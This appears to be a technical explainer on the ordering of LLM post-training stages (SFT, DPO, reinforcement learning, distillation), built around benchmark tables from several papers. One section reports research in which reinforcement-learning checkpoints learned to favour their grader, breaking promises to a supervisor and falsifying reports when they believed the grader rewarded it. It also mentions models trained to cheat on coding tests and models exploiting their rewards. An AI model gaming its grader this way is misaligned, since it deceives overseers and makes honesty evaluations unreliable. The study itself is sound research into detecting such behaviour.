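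Controlling for length removes one known bias. In experiments by He and colleagues, online DPO's helpful answers averaged 654 characters, compared with 275 for offline DPO. They won 89.8% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 81.3% for offline DPO. The researchers' online method won 92.7% with an average of 362 characters, so much of the extra length was unnecessary. On harmlessness the bias may run the other way, since online DPO shortened the average answer from 115 characters to 45. Length control would not detect other biases, such as a preference for flattery or a particular format. The most convincing results combine several of these checks, because different checks are less likely to make the same errors.

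### When a model learns what its grader rewards

A model may also learn to act on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its answers. An independent evaluator might not detect this if the model behaves well whenever it expects to be graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

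A model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows its grader behave identically when the developer and grader want the same thing. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership wanted another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies wrote different code, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model could not imitate examples of an AI obeying its grader.

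Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the later checkpoints favoured the grader more. This increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tests. Preferences between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The next experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

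| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the grader rewarded dishonesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. An ordinary honesty evaluation could therefore overstate the late checkpoint's honesty.

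To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

These results don't compare reinforcement learning with DPO, because the main experiments include no DPO-trained model. The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, so it cannot show whether the cause is the policy-gradient update, the verifiable rewards, the amount of training or something else about the run. Online DPO also makes highly graded answers more common, so it could plausibly encourage the same tendency. Offline DPO uses no new scores from a grader, but its labels still reflect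 some judge's preferences, and a capable model might learn to anticipate them. Testing whether the methods differ would require training the same starting model with each method, using the same judge and a similar amount of training, and then applying the contrasting documents to each resulting model.

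## Preference training before or after reinforcement learning

Many developers of open models use both preference training and RLVR but disagree about which should come first. Testing the order takes a lot of time and compute, because changing an early stage means repeating every stage after it. One reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family took about 15 days. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that these demands kept them from testing every choice of data and algorithm. Most published orders are therefore based on a few partial tests and the developers' judgement.

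### DPO first in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 in 2024 with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert and Timbers, who both later worked on Olmo 3, describe this as the point when open developers settled on a standard three-stage recipe. Olmo 3 kept the same order in late 2025 for both its main variants. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly.

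The Olmo team put DPO after SFT because imitation had stopped helping. An early 7-billion-parameter version of Think averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5. Applying delta learning, the team instead ran DPO with those same answers preferred over ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which raised the average to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from each of the SFT and DPO models to test whether DPO was still worth including before reinforcement learning.

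| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
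| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus (code) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

The run that started from DPO finished 2.2 points higher on average and led on eight of the ten benchmarks. The run that started from SFT led on ZebraLogic and IFEval, by 0.2 and 0.5 points. GPQA accounts for about a third of the average lead, partly because reinforcement learning lowered the SFT model's score on it. Each starting point was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

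The DPO model's average score was 2.6 points above the SFT model's before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points above it afterwards, so most of the lead survived but it did not grow. The paper calls the DPO model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but these averages don't show that DPO helps the next stage work better. On AIME 2024 and both code benchmarks, the DPO model was slightly better before reinforcement learning than after it.

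The two runs also used different prompts. Before each run, the team sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The DPO model solved more prompts, so its run used a harder set. The difference probably matters little, because the SFT model did about as well when trained on the prompts chosen for the DPO model.

A larger limitation is that the runs lasted only 1,000 steps. The released 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 88.2 on IFEval, compared with 82.3 in this test, so more reinforcement learning could still have improved the results. With longer training, the SFT start might have caught up on more benchmarks. It came close on AIME 2025, where it began five points behind.

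### Setting behaviour before rewarding results

A broader argument for this order is that a program checking answers rewards only what it checks. It gives a correct solution full marks whether the explanation is clear, rude or partly in the wrong language. Developers who intend to optimise heavily for such a reward therefore have reason to train good behaviour first. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgement. The book's pipeline for a web agent follows the same sequence, using DPO on verdicts from safety guardrails before reinforcement learning in a browser. The argument is especially practical for agents, because they can do harm if they explore real websites during training.

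Efficiency is another reason to run preference training first. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) trained a model for legal, tax and news work with DPO before reinforcement learning. They argue that a model can learn its identity and the required output format more efficiently from preference pairs than from its own trial and error. Reinforcement learning can reward the right format only after the model happens to produce it. If the checking program cannot find an answer in any of the model's attempts, they all score zero and provide no training signal for GRPO.

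This argument depends on the habits surviving the reinforcement learning stage. A KL penalty towards the DPO model would help to protect them, but the Olmo team removed it to allow larger changes to the policy, and found that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
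| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the AIME 2025 score and left safety almost unchanged, but it removed more than a third of the 27.5 points that DPO had added on AlpacaEval 2. Training behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore worked better for safety than for chat quality, although DPO had lowered the safety score from its peak after SFT.

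### DPO last in Llama 4

Meta used the opposite order for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for any token. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. This was a large change from Llama 3, which Meta trained without online reinforcement learning.

Meta's reason was that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much. A model that has learned to answer in one narrow way tries fewer alternatives during reinforcement learning, so it has fewer chances to find a better method. Meta reports that this reduced accuracy, particularly in reasoning, code and mathematics. To keep SFT light, Meta used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed more than half of the SFT data. For the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, it removed 95%. It used DPO at the end to correct remaining problems with answer quality.

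The post gives no scores for the alternative order. Meta also changed the SFT data, selected harder prompts and kept filtering out easy ones as the model improved. Any of these could explain the better results. Meta changed the amount of DPO too, which further complicates the comparison because a short DPO stage before reinforcement learning might constrain the model very little.

Olmo 3 partly tests Meta's concern. After reinforcement learning, the model that had first been trained with DPO scored higher on the two AIME tests and the two code benchmarks than the model that went straight from SFT. But reinforcement learning improved the DPO model less than the SFT model on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. DPO may have restricted exploration, or the DPO model may just have had less room to improve because it started out stronger. The DPO model's answers had lower entropy, meaning they were less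 varied, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

### Scores before and after alignment in Apertus 1.5

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*) also put preference training after reinforcement learning, and they published scores for each stage. They first ran SFT, including a separate stage for long documents, and then RLVR on mathematics, code, instruction following and other tasks with checkable answers. They then ran DPO, using only online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and offline pairs followed by online pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

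The smaller model then went through one more stage, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), to bring it closer to the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles that should guide the models. The model answers a prompt, and a judge reads the answer with the charter and writes suggestions for improving it. The training program adds those suggestions to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the suggestions in the prompt.

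In the table, the model answers without its optional reasoning mode. The developers never used the held-out benchmarks to choose between versions.

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | RL | DPO | SDPO | 70B: SFT | RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development average | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Held-out average | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
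| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Agreement with the charter's principles | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 72.2 |

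The clearest reason for ending with preference training is that reinforcement learning barely changed the chat scores. It improved instruction following, mathematics and planning, but it also made the larger model's answers shorter. DPO then more than doubled that model's AlpacaEval score and restored the length of its answers, while its IFEval score fell by only one point.

DPO raised the development average by more than reinforcement learning did in both models, which is surprising for a stage meant mainly to improve answer quality. But the reinforcement learning runs were short, at 480 steps for the smaller model and 180 for the larger one, and scores were still rising when they ended, especially for the smaller model. The DPO prompts also included mathematics, code and reasoning, so a longer reinforcement learning stage could have produced some of the same gains before DPO began.

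DPO helped less on the held-out benchmarks, adding 2.4 points to the smaller model's average and only 0.7 to the larger one's. Its gains on the development benchmarks may be partly due to choices that suited those benchmarks, but the held-out set also has no chat tests, where DPO helped most. The larger model also lost 8.5 points on BBH and 3.8 on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the school mathematics benchmark.

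SDPO took two hours and used 8,354 prompts. It raised charter alignment by 9.9 points and AlpacaEval by 10.0 but lowered MATH by 3.2 and tool use by 4.7, so even a short final stage can undo some earlier work. The developers left SDPO out of the larger model because the model's mathematics score fell in tests. After the release, they traced the fall to mismatched tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs, a software error that had looked like a problem with the order of stages. With the settings corrected, SDPO raised the larger model's charter alignment by 2.4 points and left most other abilities unchanged.

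### Why these results do not settle the order

In the Apertus report, Xu and colleagues also tested several training paths starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Their instruction-following results can be shown alongside those from Olmo 3. The two projects used different data and settings, and only Olmo 3's model reasoned before answering, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

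| IFEval score | SFT | DPO only | RL only | DPO, then RL | RL, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, offline DPO | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | – |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online DPO | 80.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 | – | 89.6 |

Both rows are reasonably controlled comparisons, but neither includes both orders. The Olmo results show the effect of adding DPO before reinforcement learning, and the Apertus results show the effect of adding it afterwards. In each case, the model with both stages also had more training than the models with one. On the benchmark in the table, adding DPO first made little difference to Olmo's score, while adding it last raised Apertus's by 3.8 points. Adding DPO first raised Olmo's average across ten benchmarks by 2.2 points.

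Whether DPO is online or offline may matter as much as its place in the order of training stages. Offline DPO alone left the Apertus model's IFEval score at 80.0, almost the same as after SFT. Online DPO matched reinforcement learning, even though a judge scored the answers for helpfulness and no program checked whether they followed the instructions.

This difference may also affect how much of the earlier training remains after a final DPO stage. Offline pairs from other models can pull a policy away from what it learned in reinforcement learning. Online pairs contain only answers the policy already gives, so they should be less likely to do this. The larger Apertus model kept nearly all of its gains in instruction following when offline and then online DPO followed reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 used offline pairs before reinforcement learning, which could then reverse the small loss in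 instruction following. Each order may suit the data its developer used.

A direct test of the order would start from one SFT model and use the same preference and reinforcement learning prompts both ways. It would tune the learning rate and length of each stage separately for each order, because settings that suit DPO before reinforcement learning may be too aggressive after it. It would also need several runs, since many differences in the Olmo comparison are only one or two points. By that standard, Llama 4 is only evidence that its order worked for Meta, and Tülu 3 is relevant mainly as the precedent that Olmo 3 followed.

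### Leaving out the SFT stage

Thomson, the professional model by Chen and colleagues, has no separate SFT stage. Its developers at Thomson Reuters started with Qwen models that already followed instructions and wanted to add specialist knowledge without losing general ability. They found that further SFT changed the models too aggressively and made them quickly lose existing skills, even when the data covered many subjects. DPO and reinforcement learning did less damage to those skills.

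The main stages were as follows.

1. The developers edited the model's weights to weaken certain politically slanted responses, then used DPO to bring its values closer to a public constitution.
2. They continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, about a third of them from curated company documents. They averaged the resulting weights with those from before this stage to recover lost abilities.
3. They ran DPO on a broad set of tasks, then on research tasks with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.
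4. They ran reinforcement learning on short and varied questions, then on complete research projects.

This sequence still includes much of what SFT normally teaches. The continued pretraining data included documents rewritten as tasks and instructions, and the DPO loss included an SFT term on the chosen answer. The developers set the weight of that term for each dataset, making it large where an answer had to match known facts or a fixed format, and small or zero where many answers could be equally good, as with style or refusals. Thomson therefore mostly merges SFT into other stages rather than omitting it, and the Qwen models had already been post-trained.

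Across the developers' benchmarks, the larger Thomson averaged 78.5, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model it came from, although its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. These scores reflect the combined effects of new data, weight averaging, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the contribution of skipping SFT cannot be determined from them. Skipping SFT may also suit only models that already follow instructions, because a newly pretrained model has fewer such skills to forget and more need to learn them.

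### Recipes without a DPO stage

Several prominent models from 2026 seem to have no DPO stage at all. The table follows the survey by Lambert and Timbers.

| Model | Date | Main post-training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | SFT on text, then RL on text and images together |
| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |
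| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | SFT, then RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | at least ten specialist models, distillation into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from over ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | three specialist RL runs, SFT on their reasoning, a final RL run |

The table summarises only the main stages, so it does not rule out a small amount of DPO, particularly in training the specialists. It also does not include measurements of how adding DPO would have affected the models. The table is evidence that developers can build leading models without a prominent DPO stage, but not that DPO would have made those models worse.

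The specialist recipes avoid part of the ordering problem. Training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually forces trade-offs between them. Developers of MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra instead trained a separate model for each area, then combined them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own answers, and training minimises

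$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta,$$

where the teacher is the specialist for that kind of prompt. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the student's log-probability is higher by 1.6, which counts against choosing that token so often. The student gets a signal at every token instead of one reward per answer, and it can learn from all the specialists during the same stage. The order of training still matters within each specialist, but no specialist has to preserve the skills of the others.

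Developers can also use preferences without DPO, by including a judge's scores in the reinforcement learning stage. Olmo 3's training included both DPO and a judge's scores. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts for Think's reinforcement learning were general chat, and a language model scored the answers to these between 0 and 1. Programs checked the answers to the other prompts.

Ettinger and colleagues compared this mixture with reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. With instruction-following prompts alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval scores high. In each area, it earned less reward during training than runs devoted to that area but did at least as well on the benchmarks, which suggests that the models trained on a single area had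 partly learned to exploit their rewards.

This comparison is better evidence for mixing rewards than the success of any complete recipe, because both runs started from the same model. But mixing does not always protect chat quality. Chat made up 29% of the prompts listed for reinforcement learning in the Instruct models, yet the 32-billion-parameter version lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 during that stage.

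## How one stage changes what the next can learn

Neither Olmo 3 nor Apertus 1.5 tested both orders of preference training and reinforcement learning, and in one idealised case there would be nothing to test. Suppose that two stages each maximise a reward minus a KL penalty and reach their exact optimum, and that the later stage uses the earlier stage's policy as its reference. The final policy is then

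$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta_1 + r_2(x,y)/\beta_2}.$$

In ideal training, swapping the stages only swaps two terms of a sum, so the order makes no difference. Order matters in practice because real training doesn't fully reach this ideal.

SFT uses no reward, and given enough training it makes the model reproduce the example answers, so it can overwrite what the model learned from earlier reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning after SFT instead reweights the answers that the model has learned to imitate. *SRFT* (2025) compared the two orders on reasoning tasks and found that SFT after reinforcement learning did worse on every benchmark. The entropy of the model's outputs also levelled off after about 90 steps of the later SFT, which the paper interprets as a lost capacity to learn. That evidence is indirect, since entropy could also level off once a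 model has fitted the examples.

Reinforcement learning falls short of the ideal because it learns only from answers that the model samples. An earlier stage changes the model's weights. It also changes the training data for any later stage that learns from the model's own samples.

Two models can both average 50% on a benchmark of 100 problems, yet GRPO may be able to improve only one of them. If GRPO samples eight answers per problem and the first model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, a typical group earns four rewards of 1 and four of 0. Correct answers in that group get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. All eight rewards are equal less than 1% of the time. The second model always gives the same answer to a given problem, and that answer is right for 50 problems and wrong for the other 50. The eight rewards in each of its groups are therefore always equal, so every advantage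 is zero and GRPO provides no training signal.

Earlier training can add to this signal or remove it. Raising the chance of success on a problem from 1% to 10% increases the share of useful groups from 8% to 57%. Raising it further to 99% brings the share back down to 8%.

### Chat before or after mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues ran two online DPO stages in both orders, one stage on mathematics with checked answers and the other on chat prompts scored by a reward model. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

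| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training hurt mathematics performance whether it came first or last. When it came last, it erased the 11.3 points that mathematics training had added to the MATH500 score and left the model 14 points below where it started. Mathematics training after chat training repaired the model's mathematics performance and raised its AlpacaEval score by 9 points. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a checkable reward helps on chat benchmarks because they include some mathematics and code questions.

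The two orders used different amounts of chat data. The chat-first model was trained on 1,000 chat prompts before 100,000 mathematics problems, while the mathematics-first model was trained on 100,000 chat prompts in its final stage. The mathematics-first model's higher AlpacaEval score may therefore come from having 100 times as many chat prompts. The amount of data explains less of the damage to mathematics, because training on only 1,000 chat prompts had already lowered the MATH500 score to 35.0.

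The settings differed too. The final chat stage had a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a fixed reference model, whereas the final mathematics stage had a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an updated reference. The weaker penalty may have let the chat stage undo more of the earlier training.

Mixing both kinds of prompt gave the best mathematics score of the three combined runs, and its chat scores were slightly above those of chat training alone. Compared with chat followed by mathematics, the mixture scored 2.6 points higher on MATH500 but 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval. Mixing was clearly safer than ending with chat, but it was not clearly better than ending with mathematics. The standard errors on these two benchmarks are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, and they reflect variation across repeated samples of answers, not across repeated training runs.

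### Preparing a model for distillation

A training stage can raise a model's score but leave it less able to learn from the next stage. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with on-policy distillation, which several 2026 recipes use to combine specialist models. On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers, without checking whether those answers are correct.

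The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model that averaged 18.9% on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, averaged 42.1%. The table shows the student's accuracy over 200 steps of distillation, which followed different kinds of preparation.

| Preparation | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| SFT, 25 steps | 30.7 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
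| SFT, 150 steps | 33.4 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| SFT, 250 steps | 33.8 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| RLVR | 38.5 | – | 28.4 |

SFT on the teacher's correct solutions raised the peak only from 33.6% to 35.4%, but it prevented the later decline, so the final scores differ by 6 points. Much of that benefit came from SFT, since the student already scored 33.4% after 150 steps of it and distillation then added 2 points. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because its score matches runs that limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, while the students given SFT first could write 8,192.

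The student that had been through reinforcement learning lost 10 points, even though it moved closer to its teacher throughout. The distillation objective rewards that resemblance, not accuracy. A high starting score does not explain the loss, since the publicly released post-trained version of Qwen3-4B started at 39.6% and lost only 0.3 points with the same teacher. The initial KL divergence does not explain it either, since it was about 0.40 for this student and 0.38 for the untrained one, which improved. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the share of the student's own tokens that the teacher would make more likely was a better indicator, though they do not claim it fully explains the results.

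Reinforcement learning did help when applied to the teacher, raising its accuracy to about 57%. An unprepared student distilled from this teacher reached 42.2%, and adding a short SFT stage for the student raised this to 43.8%. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own correct solutions left its accuracy unchanged and barely improved the student. Most of these tests used a single student and teacher, so the best recipe may differ for other pairs.

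### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

Acikgoz and colleagues also compared SFT and distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same teacher and pool of mathematics prompts, and produced several checkpoints of similar accuracy, though SFT was slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of GRPO, the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT models between 33.4% and 36.8%. The distilled models were still improving, while the SFT models had mostly stalled by step 100.

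Entropy cannot explain this gap, because the two groups' starting entropies overlapped. A plausible explanation is that distillation corrects the student's own answers, which GRPO also starts from. The best result came from stopping distillation after 50 steps, when accuracy was near its peak. Two smaller students showed the same ranking, but their distilled versions started ahead.

The SFT stage may have been unusually weak. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used to prepare students for distillation. Reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model, on a different set of problems, had already reached 38.5%, higher than any run that began with SFT.

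Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found more cases in which SFT raised a model's score without improving its score after reinforcement learning. They used over a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models on mathematics with SFT and then GRPO. In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in that later score.

Repeating examples during SFT could make the SFT score a misleading guide to the final score after reinforcement learning. With Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising for four passes through the data, but the final score stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B, repeated SFT raised the SFT score well above the pretrained model's but lowered the final score. Similarly, models trained on the shortest solutions learned them quickly but then gained less from GRPO. Still, two passes through half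 the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Held-out loss and pass@64 were better predictors. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts example solutions that it did not train on, and it rises when the model overfits. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If 4 of 256 sampled answers are correct, ordinary accuracy is 1.6%, but pass@64 is about 69%. Pass@64 is more relevant to GRPO because a group of attempts with no correct answer provides no training signal.

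The table shows how well each measure ranked the models by their eventual scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The schedule columns compare models trained with different numbers of examples and passes, and the data columns compare models trained on different examples.

| Measure after SFT | Llama, schedule | Mistral, schedule | Llama, data | Mistral, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
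| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Ordinary accuracy still predicted final scores fairly well, so a higher SFT score is at least weak evidence of a higher final score. These correlations exclude Qwen3, whose final scores hardly varied with the amount of SFT data. Kang and colleagues also excluded held-out loss from the data comparison, because losses measured on different kinds of examples are not comparable.

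*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by measuring every model's loss on the same 199 solutions. Across its SFT datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest loss correlated at −0.92 with the estimated ceiling after reinforcement learning. The ceilings are projections, made by fitting a curve to the training results and extending it to unlimited computation.

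The results favour continuing SFT until the held-out loss levels off, but not far beyond. With 889,000 example solutions, an early switch to reinforcement learning gave a ceiling of 80.7. Using ten times as much computation on SFT, by which point the loss had levelled off, raised the ceiling to 84.0. Training far past that point was harmful, and on a dataset of easy problems the ceiling fell quickly once the loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum. Training on 1,000 examples reached an SFT score of 74.1 with less than a fiftieth of the computation the large set needed, but the score then stopped rising and there was less room for later improvement.

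Researchers disagree about how long SFT affects performance on tasks outside the training data. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that performance on such tasks peaks early in SFT and then declines, while performance on familiar tasks keeps improving. Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost ability, but not when SFT had gone on too long. Ding and colleagues, however, saw accuracy on graduate science questions rise by 30 points during long SFT on mathematics. They attribute the difference to starting from a pretrained model, whereas earlier studies used models that already followed instructions and so had more abilities that SFT could erode. The developers of Thomson also saw this kind of decline when they started SFT from instruction-following models.

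Other work changes SFT itself. Many modified losses are designed to limit overfitting or drift, while *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the transition from SFT to reinforcement learning.

### Where answers lose their variety

An earlier stage can limit a later one by reducing the diversity of the model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

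| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and increased diversity from 38% of the pretrained level to 62%. This is probably because Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, while Think imitated two teacher models. SFT can therefore narrow or broaden a model's answers, depending on the source of its training examples.

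DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The preference data also differed, so the earlier stage may not be the only cause. Meta was concerned that SFT and DPO restrict exploration, but in Think almost all the loss of diversity came from SFT, so omitting DPO would have preserved very little. This is consistent with the higher scores that Olmo 3 reached with DPO before reinforcement learning.

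Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a code benchmark, but 57% to 64% remained on mathematics and 83% on precise instructions. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less reliable, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems compared with Think's 93%.

Variety among correct answers still has practical value. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its written reasoning suppressed both scored about 49%, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and Think's by 7. Suppressing the reasoning did not restore Think's lost variety, so the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not in the format of its answers.

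The study did not test whether a model with more varied outputs learns more from the next stage. It also measured only final answers. A reasoning model could reach the same answer by many routes, so reinforcement learning would still have different attempts to compare.

### Training on demonstrations and preferences together

If one stage overwrites another, a developer could run them at the same time. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue for combining SFT and DPO this way in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*.

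The problem appears in a model with a single parameter $\theta$. Suppose the first stage minimises $(\theta-1)^2$ and the second minimises $(\theta+1)^2$. Training fully on each in turn leaves $\theta$ at −1, where the average of the two losses is 2. At $\theta = 0$ the average is only 1. More training in each stage does not close this gap, because the second stage ends at its own optimum.

Fernando and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified language model. For some pairs of datasets, training with DPO and then SFT leaves a gap that does not shrink, however the developer weights the two losses, if both stages run long enough. The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, and ordinary ones may not behave this way. It also puts DPO first, the reverse of the usual order, and does not cover a short final stage, which could stop near the compromise. Developers also do not always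 want a low SFT loss, since they often use DPO to move a model beyond its example answers.

At each training step, ALRIGHT makes a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT update otherwise. On average this follows the weighted sum of the two losses, but each step needs memory for only one of them. A variant called MAXRIGHT adapts the choice during training. Compared with sequential training on Llama 3 8B, the methods improved MMLU by up to 3% and win rate on preference data by up to 31%. The training of Llama 3 and Thomson used a limited form of the same idea, adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss.

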